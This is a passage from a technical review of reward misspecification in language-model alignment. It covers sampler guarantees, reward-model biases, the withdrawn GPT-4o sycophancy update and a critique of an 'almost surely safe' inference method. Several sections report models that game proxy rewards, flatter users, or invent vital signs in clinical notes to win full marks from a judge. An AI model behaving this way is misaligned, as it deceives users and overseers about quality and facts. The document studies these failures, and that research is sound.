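Here σ is the most the designer thinks the response's score might have to rise relative to the others. The response's weight is the probability it would have if its score rose by σ and no other score changed. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the envelope distribution.

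With the sycophancy task's settings, σ is 3 for every answer, so exp(−β·σ) is about 0.000006. An answer with a probability of only 1% then gets a weight of 0.999, nearly the same as the other answer's. The envelope therefore picks the wrong answer about half the time, as a coin flip would. Covering all 116 answers took 450 draws on average, roughly what coin flips would need, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the base model. The experiment is good evidence for labeling rare answers, but it can't show that the envelope finds them better than a simpler rule would.

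A simpler rule that also works for open-ended text is to label samples from the judge-optimized model. In the sycophancy task, this gave 4.8% errors after 256 labels, slightly worse than the envelope. The difference was clearer in a numerical simulation where the judge overrated four rare bad outcomes by different amounts. The judge-optimized model concentrated on the most overrated outcome, so labeling its samples corrected the rating of that outcome but left most of the regret, while 64 envelope labels removed nearly all of it.

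Envelope sampling is harder for long responses. Rejection sampling from the judge-optimized model can produce envelope samples, but in some of the sycophancy settings it would need an expected 13 billion proposals per accepted answer. The alternative is to train a model on the judge's score plus a bonus for rare responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this approach only on problems small enough to enumerate, and say that a scalable version for language models "remains to be demonstrated".

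### Rewards of chosen accuracy

Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the reward by using a synthetic proxy that rewarded the correct option on a chosen share of questions and a wrong option on the rest. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on multiple-choice questions from the ScienceQA test set. Sampling from the model gave 63.4% correct answers, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. A system that followed only the proxy was exactly as accurate as the proxy.

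They also sampled exactly from a more flexible target,

p(y)^α · exp(β·r(y)) / Z,

where α sets how much weight the base model's own preferences get. To choose α and β, they maximized the average probability of the correct answer on 200 questions with known answers, then tested the result on the other 4,041. If β could not go below zero, accuracy declined gradually to the baselines as the proxy got worse. If β could be negative, accuracy rose again once the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions. Such a proxy points away from the correct answer more reliably than toward it.

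Exact sampling alone would not have prevented the harm. Consider a question with two options on which the model chooses correctly 63.4% of the time, and a proxy that is right half the time. An exact tilt with α = 1 gives 60.7% correct answers at β = 1 and 51.0% at β = 4. Calibration avoids this loss by setting β to zero. If the proxy is right only 30% of the time, an exact tilt gives 31.8% correct answers at β = 4 and 70.2% at β = −4. The sampler is exact in all these cases, and the designer uses the 200 questions with known answers to choose β. Calibration would work less well if the proxy's accuracy differed between those questions and the ones that users ask later.

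### QAlign against best-of-n

Nobody can compute the tilt exactly for long responses, so comparisons there also involve sampling error. Faria and Smith compared best-of-n with QAlign, their Metropolis-Hastings method that rewrites the ends of responses. They first used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model that they had trained on correct and incorrect math solutions. On the GSM8K math problems, best-of-n did better at first, but its error rate eventually rose, while QAlign's kept falling with up to 4,096 responses per problem. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, a variant with changed numbers and irrelevant extra clauses, and QAlign needed many responses per problem just to match a majority vote that ignored the reward.

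The second experiment used Tülu3-8B-SFT, another open model, and a general-purpose reward model. It covered five test sets on math, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, with 1,024 responses per question.

| Method | How it chooses the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Highest proxy reward | 53.5% |
| Weighted vote | Vote over base-model responses, weighted by exp(β·r) | 59.2% |
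| Majority vote | Vote over base-model responses, ignoring the reward | 62.3% |
| QAlign | Vote over the responses in its chain | 67.1% |

The model's developers had trained a version of it on about 271,000 preference pairs. QAlign also did slightly better than this version, which reached 65.6% with a majority vote. These results seem to support the claim that faithful sampling protects against over-optimization. Faria and Smith nearly make this claim when they describe QAlign as robust to imperfections in the reward model.

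However, much of the gap between QAlign and best-of-n has other explanations. Only QAlign takes a vote, and a majority vote over ordinary responses already gains 8.8 of the 13.6 points without using the reward.

QAlign also tilts much less strongly toward high reward. Its tilt strength stays fixed (at β = 2 in this experiment), whereas best-of-n effectively raises the tilt as n grows. The difference can be estimated roughly because Faria and Smith chose β so that QAlign accepted about half of its proposed changes on math problems. If proxy rewards were normally distributed and every step rewrote the whole response, that acceptance rate would imply a tilt that raises the average proxy reward by 0.95 standard deviations. Taking the best of four responses raises it by 1.03, and the best of 1,024 by about 3.2. Most QAlign steps keep part of the old response, which makes acceptance more likely,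 so the real tilt was probably stronger than this estimate. But even if old and new rewards had a correlation of 0.75, the tilt would only match taking the best of about 22 responses.

The weighted vote is a better comparison for isolating sampling error. With the same β, it converges to the same answer as QAlign because both estimate the same vote under the same target distribution. QAlign still scored 7.9 points higher, so at least one method was far from that limit with 1,024 responses. This advantage suggests that better sampling can raise accuracy when the target is good. About two thirds of the advantage comes from the instruction-following test, where the weighted vote scored 49.5% and QAlign 75.4%. On the other four tests, the average difference is 3.3 points. Faria and Smith did not measure how far either method was from the target, and they tested only one β in this experiment,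 so the comparison doesn't show what better sampling would do at a β where the target is bad.

### Over-optimization with a nearly exact sampler

If faithful sampling prevented over-optimization, a faithful sampler would show none as its tilt strength increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. Like best-of-n, its *Best-of-Poisson* method returns the generated response with the highest proxy reward, but the number of responses is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

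When proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method nearly reproduces the tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues compared it with the exact tilt that has the same average proxy reward, and the method's KL divergence from the base model was higher by at most 0.007. Because the averages match, this difference equals the KL divergence of the method's distribution from the exact tilt, so the total variation distance between them is at most about 0.06.

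In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 60,000 summaries for a single prompt. The true reward was defined to equal the proxy except on the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. As μ grew, the average true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and then collapsed, much as it did under best-of-n. This decline occurred even though Best-of-Poisson was close to the exact tilt at every strength.

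Khalaf and colleagues avoid the decline by using true rewards to choose the optimization strength. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find the strength beyond which the true reward stops rising. When the proxy was wrong on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned tilt reached a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n's, starting at around 50 draws. In a second experiment, they trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Tuning again found the peak of the true reward where one existed. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best tilt was zero.

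They also state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as the strength increases, for methods that include exact tilting, but this needs a further condition. A counterexample comes from adding a fourth answer to the three-answer case of dull, good and exploiting answers, with a base probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 5. Under exact sampling, the average true reward then goes from 0.44 at β = 0 to 0.53 at β = 1, −0.54 at β = 4 and 4.07 at β = 12, so it turns twice. For exact tilts, the theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases, as it does in their first experiment. If that condition fails, a method that looks for a single peak may settle on the wrong one.

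### Comparing samplers at the same strength

A fair test of the claim compares faithful and unfaithful methods at the same average proxy reward. Suppose again that proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model. The true reward equals the proxy reward up to 0.95, then falls linearly to 0 at a proxy reward of 1. Direct calculation gives the following results.

| Average proxy reward | n for best-of-n | Average true reward, best-of-n | β for the exact tilt | Average true reward, exact tilt |
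|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.677 | 3.6 | 0.663 |
| 0.857 | 6 | 0.719 | 7.0 | 0.702 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.592 | 20 | 0.582 |
| 0.975 | 39 | 0.411 | 40 | 0.407 |

The two methods rise and fall together, with best-of-n slightly ahead at every strength above zero. Exact sampling can do much worse than best-of-n when some proxy errors are very large. In the example from Gans, half of the responses are good, and 1% of the poor ones have a spurious feature that gives them a very high proxy reward. An exact tilt at β = 2 and best-of-4 both reach an average proxy reward of about 0.78, but the exact tilt returns a good response 76% of the time, compared with 92% for best-of-4. Best-of-4 uses only the order of the scores and can make a response at most four times as likely as before, whereas the exponential tilt depends on how large each score is.

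The advantage in these experiments comes mostly from a fixed tilt strength. Fixing the tilt is still useful, because a designer can add computation without relying more heavily on the proxy. But the designer could instead stop best-of-n at a small n. Both approaches need some evidence about the true reward to decide where to stop.

Huang and colleagues similarly separate the amount of computation from how strongly the sampler optimizes the reward. In best-of-n, n sets both, while InferenceTimePessimism, their sampler with a chi-squared penalty, has a separate parameter for each. In the GSM8K tests where best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy and average proxy reward both leveled off, though it still needed a well-chosen β to perform strongly. The comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of faithful sampling, because it also changes the shape of the target.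 A chi-squared penalty gives high scores less weight than an exponential tilt does.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the selection rule. Four small language models jointly scored answers to GSM8K problems, and one of them generated the candidates. The weights on the models' scores define the reward. Wang and colleagues calibrated these weights on 200 problems with known answers, then either sampled a candidate with probability proportional to its exponentiated score or chose the highest-scoring one. The table shows average accuracy for budgets of 20 to 200 candidates.

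| Model that generates candidates | No selection | Calibrated weights, sampling | Calibrated weights, top score | Equal weights, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 71.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Taking the top-scoring candidate ignores the target distribution, yet it was more accurate than sampling in all four cases, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. For the three weaker generators, calibrating the weights had a larger effect, adding 5 to 10 points over equal weights. With Gemma-3 or Qwen2 as the generator, calibration put most of the weight on Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four models. Once the reward has been improved using known answers, relying on it more heavily can increase accuracy, and a sampler that preserves the target distribution's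 randomness misses part of that gain.

### Clinical notes

The clinical experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues keeps the training method fixed and changes only the reward, though it has no exact sampler. Qwen3-4B wrote medical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. Qwen3-8B judged how complete the notes were, using scoring rules that gave credit for documented vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented measurements, and the judge gave it full marks.

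Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's rules after seeing eight notes with reference scores. The eight notes came from the base model in one version and from the envelope in the other. The note writer was then trained against each corrected judge with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference scores and graded the results. The table shows the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs, followed by the average quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

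| Training updates | Rules corrected with base-model notes | Rules corrected with envelope notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6%, quality 0.651 | 1.6%, quality 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5%, quality 0.663 | 0.5%, quality 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1%, quality 0.589 | 2.1%, quality 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8%, quality 0.563 | 1.0%, quality 0.658 |

Both versions raised the original judge's completeness score, from 0.830 to 0.875 with base-model notes and to 0.852 with envelope notes. Each corrected judge also scored its own trained model above the untrained one. Training therefore succeeded by the proxy's standard in both cases, and the outcomes differed because the proxies differed. The damage came from training against the judge with the worse rules beyond 32 updates. At that point the two versions were almost the same, so a designer who stopped there would have seen little reason to worry about that judge.

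The size of the effect is uncertain. Each figure after training combines three runs of 64 notes each, and one run produced 26 of the 38 badly fabricated notes counted in the 19.8%. The 95% interval for the difference after 128 updates runs from 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points. An earlier version with different models showed the same pattern in a single run. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the share of badly fabricated notes from 0.8% to 22.1%. Correcting the judge lowered this share to 17.4% with base-model notes and to 0.2% with envelope notes.

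In this experiment, the envelope did no better than labeling samples from the judge-optimized model. After 64 updates, that simpler rule led to one badly fabricated note out of 192, compared with four for the envelope and 29 for base-model labels. The two better methods had 17 of their 24 labeled notes in common. They did better than base-model labels because they labeled notes that optimization had already affected.

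### What stood in for the true reward

Every experiment needs a substitute for h, and the choice limits what its results can show. On ScienceQA and GSM8K, the substitute is an answer key. This makes reward errors easy to count, but a designer with an answer key for every question would have little use for a learned reward. For advice, medical judgment or a long report, there may be no single answer to check, and no way to hold the kind of vote that produced much of QAlign's advantage on math problems.

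AI judges allow the experiments to cover open-ended text, but they add their own errors. In the clinical study, GPT-5.6 Terra's scores guided the correction of the rules, and Terra also graded the final notes, so some of the measured improvement in quality may be better agreement with Terra. The counts of invented vital signs are more convincing because a person can check each number against the transcript. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that no physicians reviewed the notes.

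Khalaf and colleagues' second experiment used an existing reward model, AlpacaRM, both as the true reward and as the source of the comparisons that trained the proxies. The proxies could be wrong because they were small, had limited data or learned from randomly flipped labels. But they could not inherit a mistake that human raters make consistently, such as preferring answers that match their own views, because the experiment counted whatever AlpacaRM preferred as correct.

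Small answer sets make exact sampling possible, but they also make the reward unusually easy to fix. In the sycophancy task, 116 labels covered every answer the model could give, so they could reveal every flaw in the reward. Open-ended text has too many possible responses to label them all, so labels can correct only flaws that appear in a sample or resemble flaws that do.

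## How far rewards in real use depart from intentions

In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers planted the reward error. In practice, whether a sampler guarantee carries over to behavior depends on errors that developers introduce unintentionally and may not notice. One of the best-documented cases of such an error in a deployed product is an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

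OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

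A weighted average can produce this effect even if no existing signal changes. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 lower if user ratings have a weight of 20%, and 0.5 higher if they have a weight of 50%. If the base model flatters 3% of the time, an exact tilt at β = 4 gives 0.6% flattering answers at the 20% weight and 18.6% at the 50% weight. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

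OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for deployment measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results and later called that decision "the wrong call".

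The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because the trial's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let behavioral problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

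OpenAI published no comparison that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the user ratings is unknown. Its intention is clearer, because its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

Public reward models are easier to measure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is correct, and passes if it scores that one highest. Guessing would pass 25% of the time. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It reached 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on recognizing responses that address the request, but only 77.6% on math and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter. A year later, the highest score in a comparison by *Skill-RM*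 (2026) was 85.0%.

The high scores may partly reflect shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the same benchmark for surface features that separate correct from incorrect responses. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals separated the two with 100% precision. In the questions about addressing the request, the main clues were length and formatting. These findings show that shortcuts are available but don't establish that reward models use them.

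RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests for such shortcuts by pairing a correct response with an incorrect one and varying which has the more attractive length or formatting. Guessing gives 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these results, among others:

| Reward model | Style favors the correct response | Style is matched | Style favors the incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
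| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first two models do worse than guessing when style and correctness conflict. The last one, trained on 40 million preference pairs, mostly avoids this problem, so reward models can improve a great deal on a known weakness.

A designer still can't determine from benchmark accuracy how much true reward an exact sampler would lose. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged but has the same effect on the tilted distribution as doubling β. In the two-answer case with the backwards proxy, doubling the scores at β = 2 raises the rate of bad answers from 18.6% to 62.8%. A benchmark can also miss the rare responses that a strong tilt makes common.

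A reward model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. For tasks that depend on an individual user's preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found correlations of only 0.26 and 0.37, even with the best of three benchmarks. Malik and colleagues add that the best reward model depends on which model it will train, and that performance can drop significantly if the two come from different model families.

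### Agreement between raters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the feedback that trains reward models as noisy, subjective and variable between raters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives one indication of how much raters disagree. In that study, three leading AI models judged whether medical and scientific responses met specific criteria. Their agreement with human experts was between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, where 100 is perfect. Agreement among human graders on similar tasks is in the same range.

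Using several raters reduces the effect of their independent mistakes, but not of biases they all share. If five raters each err independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. The evidence that Lamparth and colleagues review suggests several shared biases. Always choosing the longer response reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large datasets, though this is only modestly above chance and some longer answers are better. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs and to mark down expressions of uncertainty.

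AI judges also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges from different companies. Six such judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five judges built on open models raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.8, but more independent evidence did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

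### Biases toward length, confidence and style

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models, including the one with the highest score on RewardBench 2. To measure length bias, they paired an incorrect solution to a math problem with either a concise correct solution (171 words on average) or a wordier version of it (477 words). An unbiased reward model would choose the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older model chose it much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models chose it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

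The audit also tested hedging by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer. When the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the direct one higher. Sampling exactly from a target based on such a reward would make the model sound more certain than it should.

Other work finds different biases. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested whether reward models could judge answers against supplied documents. Most open models and specialist reward models did only slightly better than chance. Many favored short answers, and they often preferred attempts to answer over responses saying that the documents were insufficient.

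Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. The audit found ten features that raised the reward model's score but that a leading AI judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation attributed to a named official. The model's benchmark score of 84.1% did not reveal these features, though optimization won't necessarily exploit all ten.

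Fein and colleagues reduced some biases without retraining the reward model. For hedging, they averaged the model's internal activations on hedged answers and on direct ones, took the difference, and removed that direction from the activations before computing the score. The same method worked for length and answer order. It was less effective for sycophancy and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models.

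### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Removing a bias from the reward can shift optimization to a related flaw. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift *reward bias substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The table shows averages over four training runs for each penalty.

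| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points, and the model became more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging makes answers longer and that reward models already score it too low, so a length penalty favors confident answers even more.

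The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, and the experiments did not directly test whether the trained model earned higher scores by sounding confident. The experiments used only one language model, one reward model and one training dataset, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The proof varies only the base model while keeping the rewards, correction and test set fixed. In the two-answer case, for example, the backwards proxy at β = 4 makes bad answers the majority if the base model gives them 3% of the time, but they stay rare if it gives them one time in a million. The test score is the same in both cases.

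Developers can distinguish the outcomes by testing the optimized model, but they need to measure how the correction changes the true reward and every other feature that might be optimized, such as confidence or agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with all of these measurements. In five cases, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Even complete measurements would miss any feature the developers hadn't listed.

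### Rubrics

Developers can give an AI judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, instead of asking it for one overall score. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but it can leave out something important, and the judge can misapply it.

To examine both problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share three leading AI models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part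 criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

Using a stronger judge did not overcome the rubric's flaws. After medical training with that judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward including something, and only 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a plausible cause but did not test it by changing the weights.

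Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked how two judges scored an 8-billion-parameter model during training. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only evaluated the results. On a test of scientific questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by about 21.5 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. Using a random half of the grading criteria at each training step reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

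Both studies use AI judges as a substitute for the true reward. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make its score fall while the other score rose, but they acknowledge that a bias that changes with the model's writing style could. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting known biases in the judge, as the sycophancy experiment did.

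### Trained models and exact samplers

None of the trained models described here had a sampler guarantee. OpenAI describes none for GPT-4o. The length-penalty and rubric experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose target is not exactly the tilted distribution, because it divides rewards by their spread within a group of responses to the same prompt. This makes the effective tilt stronger where scores are close together. Training also stops after a limited number of steps. These results are therefore evidence that the rewards were misspecified, but not that a certified sampler failed. An exact sampler with the same rewards might have behaved better or worse.

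The audits of reward models don't depend on any training method. If a reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, every exact tilt toward that reward raises the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one.

Best-of-n selection also isolates the reward's effect from the effects of training. Lamparth and colleagues used it to retest a published correction for length bias, having each of five reward models choose among 64 responses per prompt. When they pooled general prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K math problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.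 The 3.6-point loss came from the change in the reward, since the selection rule and candidate responses stayed the same.

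## How alignment papers word their guarantees

To prove that a language model's outputs are safe, researchers need a formal definition of "safe". They often define it by a learned score, which can err in the same ways as the reward models and AI judges that developers use in training. The theorem is then about the score, but the title and abstract may describe the result in ordinary words that seem to cover real harm. To see the difference, a reader has to check what "safe" means in the definitions, the algorithm and the tests.

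### A safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduce InferenceGuard, a method that steers a model toward safe responses without changing its weights. In the abstract, they promise safety "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one".

Their theory treats text generation as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a limit on some cost. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each token can add a safety cost, and the finished response has a task cost, the negative of a reward for helpfulness.

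The usual constraint limits only the average total safety cost. If 19 responses out of 20 have a safety cost of 0 and one has a safety cost of 100, the average is 5, which satisfies a limit of 10. Ji and colleagues want a stricter condition, in which every response the model can produce stays within the limit.

They therefore add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at the full budget, which is 10 in their experiments. After each token, it becomes

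(z − safety cost of the token) / γ,

where γ = 0.999 gives later costs slightly less weight. Ignoring γ, costs of 4, 3 and 2 reduce the budget from 10 to 6, then 3, then 1. Another cost of 2 would overdraw it. Once z is zero or less, the task cost becomes infinite. With this change, Ji and colleagues no longer need a separate constraint, because a policy that minimizes the average task cost has to avoid overdrawing the budget.

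### What "almost surely" refers to

The phrase comes from their Theorem 2. If an optimal policy exists and its average cost is finite, then that policy stays within the budget with probability one. This follows because a response over the budget has infinite cost, so giving it any positive probability would make the average cost infinite.

The argument is valid, but it assumes the hard part. The model's choice of tokens completely determines the text, so an optimal policy can return the response with the lowest task cost among those within the budget. The theorem then establishes only that this response is within the budget, and it gives no way to find the response.

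The proof also doesn't depend on what the safety cost measures. Suppose that in the two-answer case a backwards cost model assigns 11 to the good answer and 0 to the bad one. With a budget of 10, the only policy with a finite cost always gives the bad answer, and by Theorem 2 this policy is almost surely safe. The exact tilt toward the backwards proxy still produced some good answers.

Ji and colleagues also assume that safety costs are never negative, which they call natural for language models. If costs can be negative, harmless text can offset the cost of harmful text. A passage with a cost of −5 followed by one with a cost of 12 gives a total of 7, which is within the budget even though the second passage alone is not. Most of the average costs they report are negative, including −1.01 and −2.94 for the two main InferenceGuard runs, so their cost model does not seem to meet the assumption.

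### From the theorem to the program

InferenceGuard looks for a good response with a beam search, which develops many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly drops the worst. It repeats these steps until the responses are up to 128 tokens long:

1. The base model extends the current partial responses by 32 tokens, giving 128 continuations.
2. A learned network, the critic, estimates whether each unfinished response will end within the budget and how helpful it will be. Responses that it expects to exceed the budget get a large penalty.
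3. The program keeps the best quarter.

If no continuation looks acceptable, the program tries again and avoids tokens it has already used at the same positions. If that also fails, it continues with what it has. Theorem 2 does not apply to this program, because nothing shows that the search finds the optimal policy. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the right selection rule is not enough to work out how many samples they will need.

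The paper tests InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety research, using two models with 7 billion parameters: Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver, which does. A response counts as safe if its total cost is at most 10. The table compares InferenceGuard with the unmodified models and with best-of-n under the same budget rule.

| Base model | Method | Responses within budget | Average helpfulness reward |
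|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 29.47% | 6.15 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500 | 65.74% | 7.78 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 |

InferenceGuard did well as a search method. But with Alpaca, about one response in eleven exceeded the budget, so the probability of staying within it was far from approaching one. With Beaver, no response exceeded the budget, and if the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the dataset's test set, the rate of over-budget responses to similar prompts is below about 0.09%, with 95% confidence.

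These percentages describe the cost model's scores. The same cost model labeled the critic's training data, guided the search and graded the results. The last step of the search picks a response within the budget if any remain, so the safety rate mostly measures how often the search finds a response that the cost model scores as within budget. A perfect search would have a safety rate of 100% even if the cost model made many mistakes.

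For example, suppose that half of a model's responses to certain prompts are harmful, and that the cost model puts 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones over the budget. A search that always returns a random response from those within the budget has a safety rate of 100%, yet 10% of its responses are harmful. InferenceGuard instead prefers the response with the highest helpfulness reward, so its share of harmful responses could be higher if they tend to score higher on that reward.

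The helpfulness figures have the same problem. With Beaver, the average reward rose from 5.83 to 10.27, but the search was maximizing that reward, and proxy rewards keep rising under over-optimization too. A low safety cost can also mean little by itself. In one baseline, the cost model guided token choices and 98.4% of responses with Beaver stayed within the budget, but the published samples are barely readable English.

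### Caveats and a new title

Ji and colleagues write that their method does not eliminate all risks, such as adversarial manipulation and emergent biases. They leave to future work whether the guarantees hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. None of these caveats covers errors in the cost model. In their impact statement, they go further than the theorem by saying that InferenceGuard "ensures almost surely safe responses" and connecting this to misinformation and bias in areas such as healthcare and law.

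The phrase "almost surely safe" has a more charitable reading. The technique is adapted from earlier reinforcement learning work that also had the phrase in its title, and specialists in that field will commonly take a safe policy to be one that satisfies its constraints. This usage causes less trouble when the cost is something an engineer can measure directly, such as a robot's distance from a wall. When the cost comes from a learned model of harmful text, a policy can be safe in the technical sense but not in the everyday one without anyone noticing.

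The journal version, by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), is titled *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. The added "On" makes the title sound more like a topic and less like an achievement, but the words "almost surely safe" remain.

### Testing the model that comes out of training

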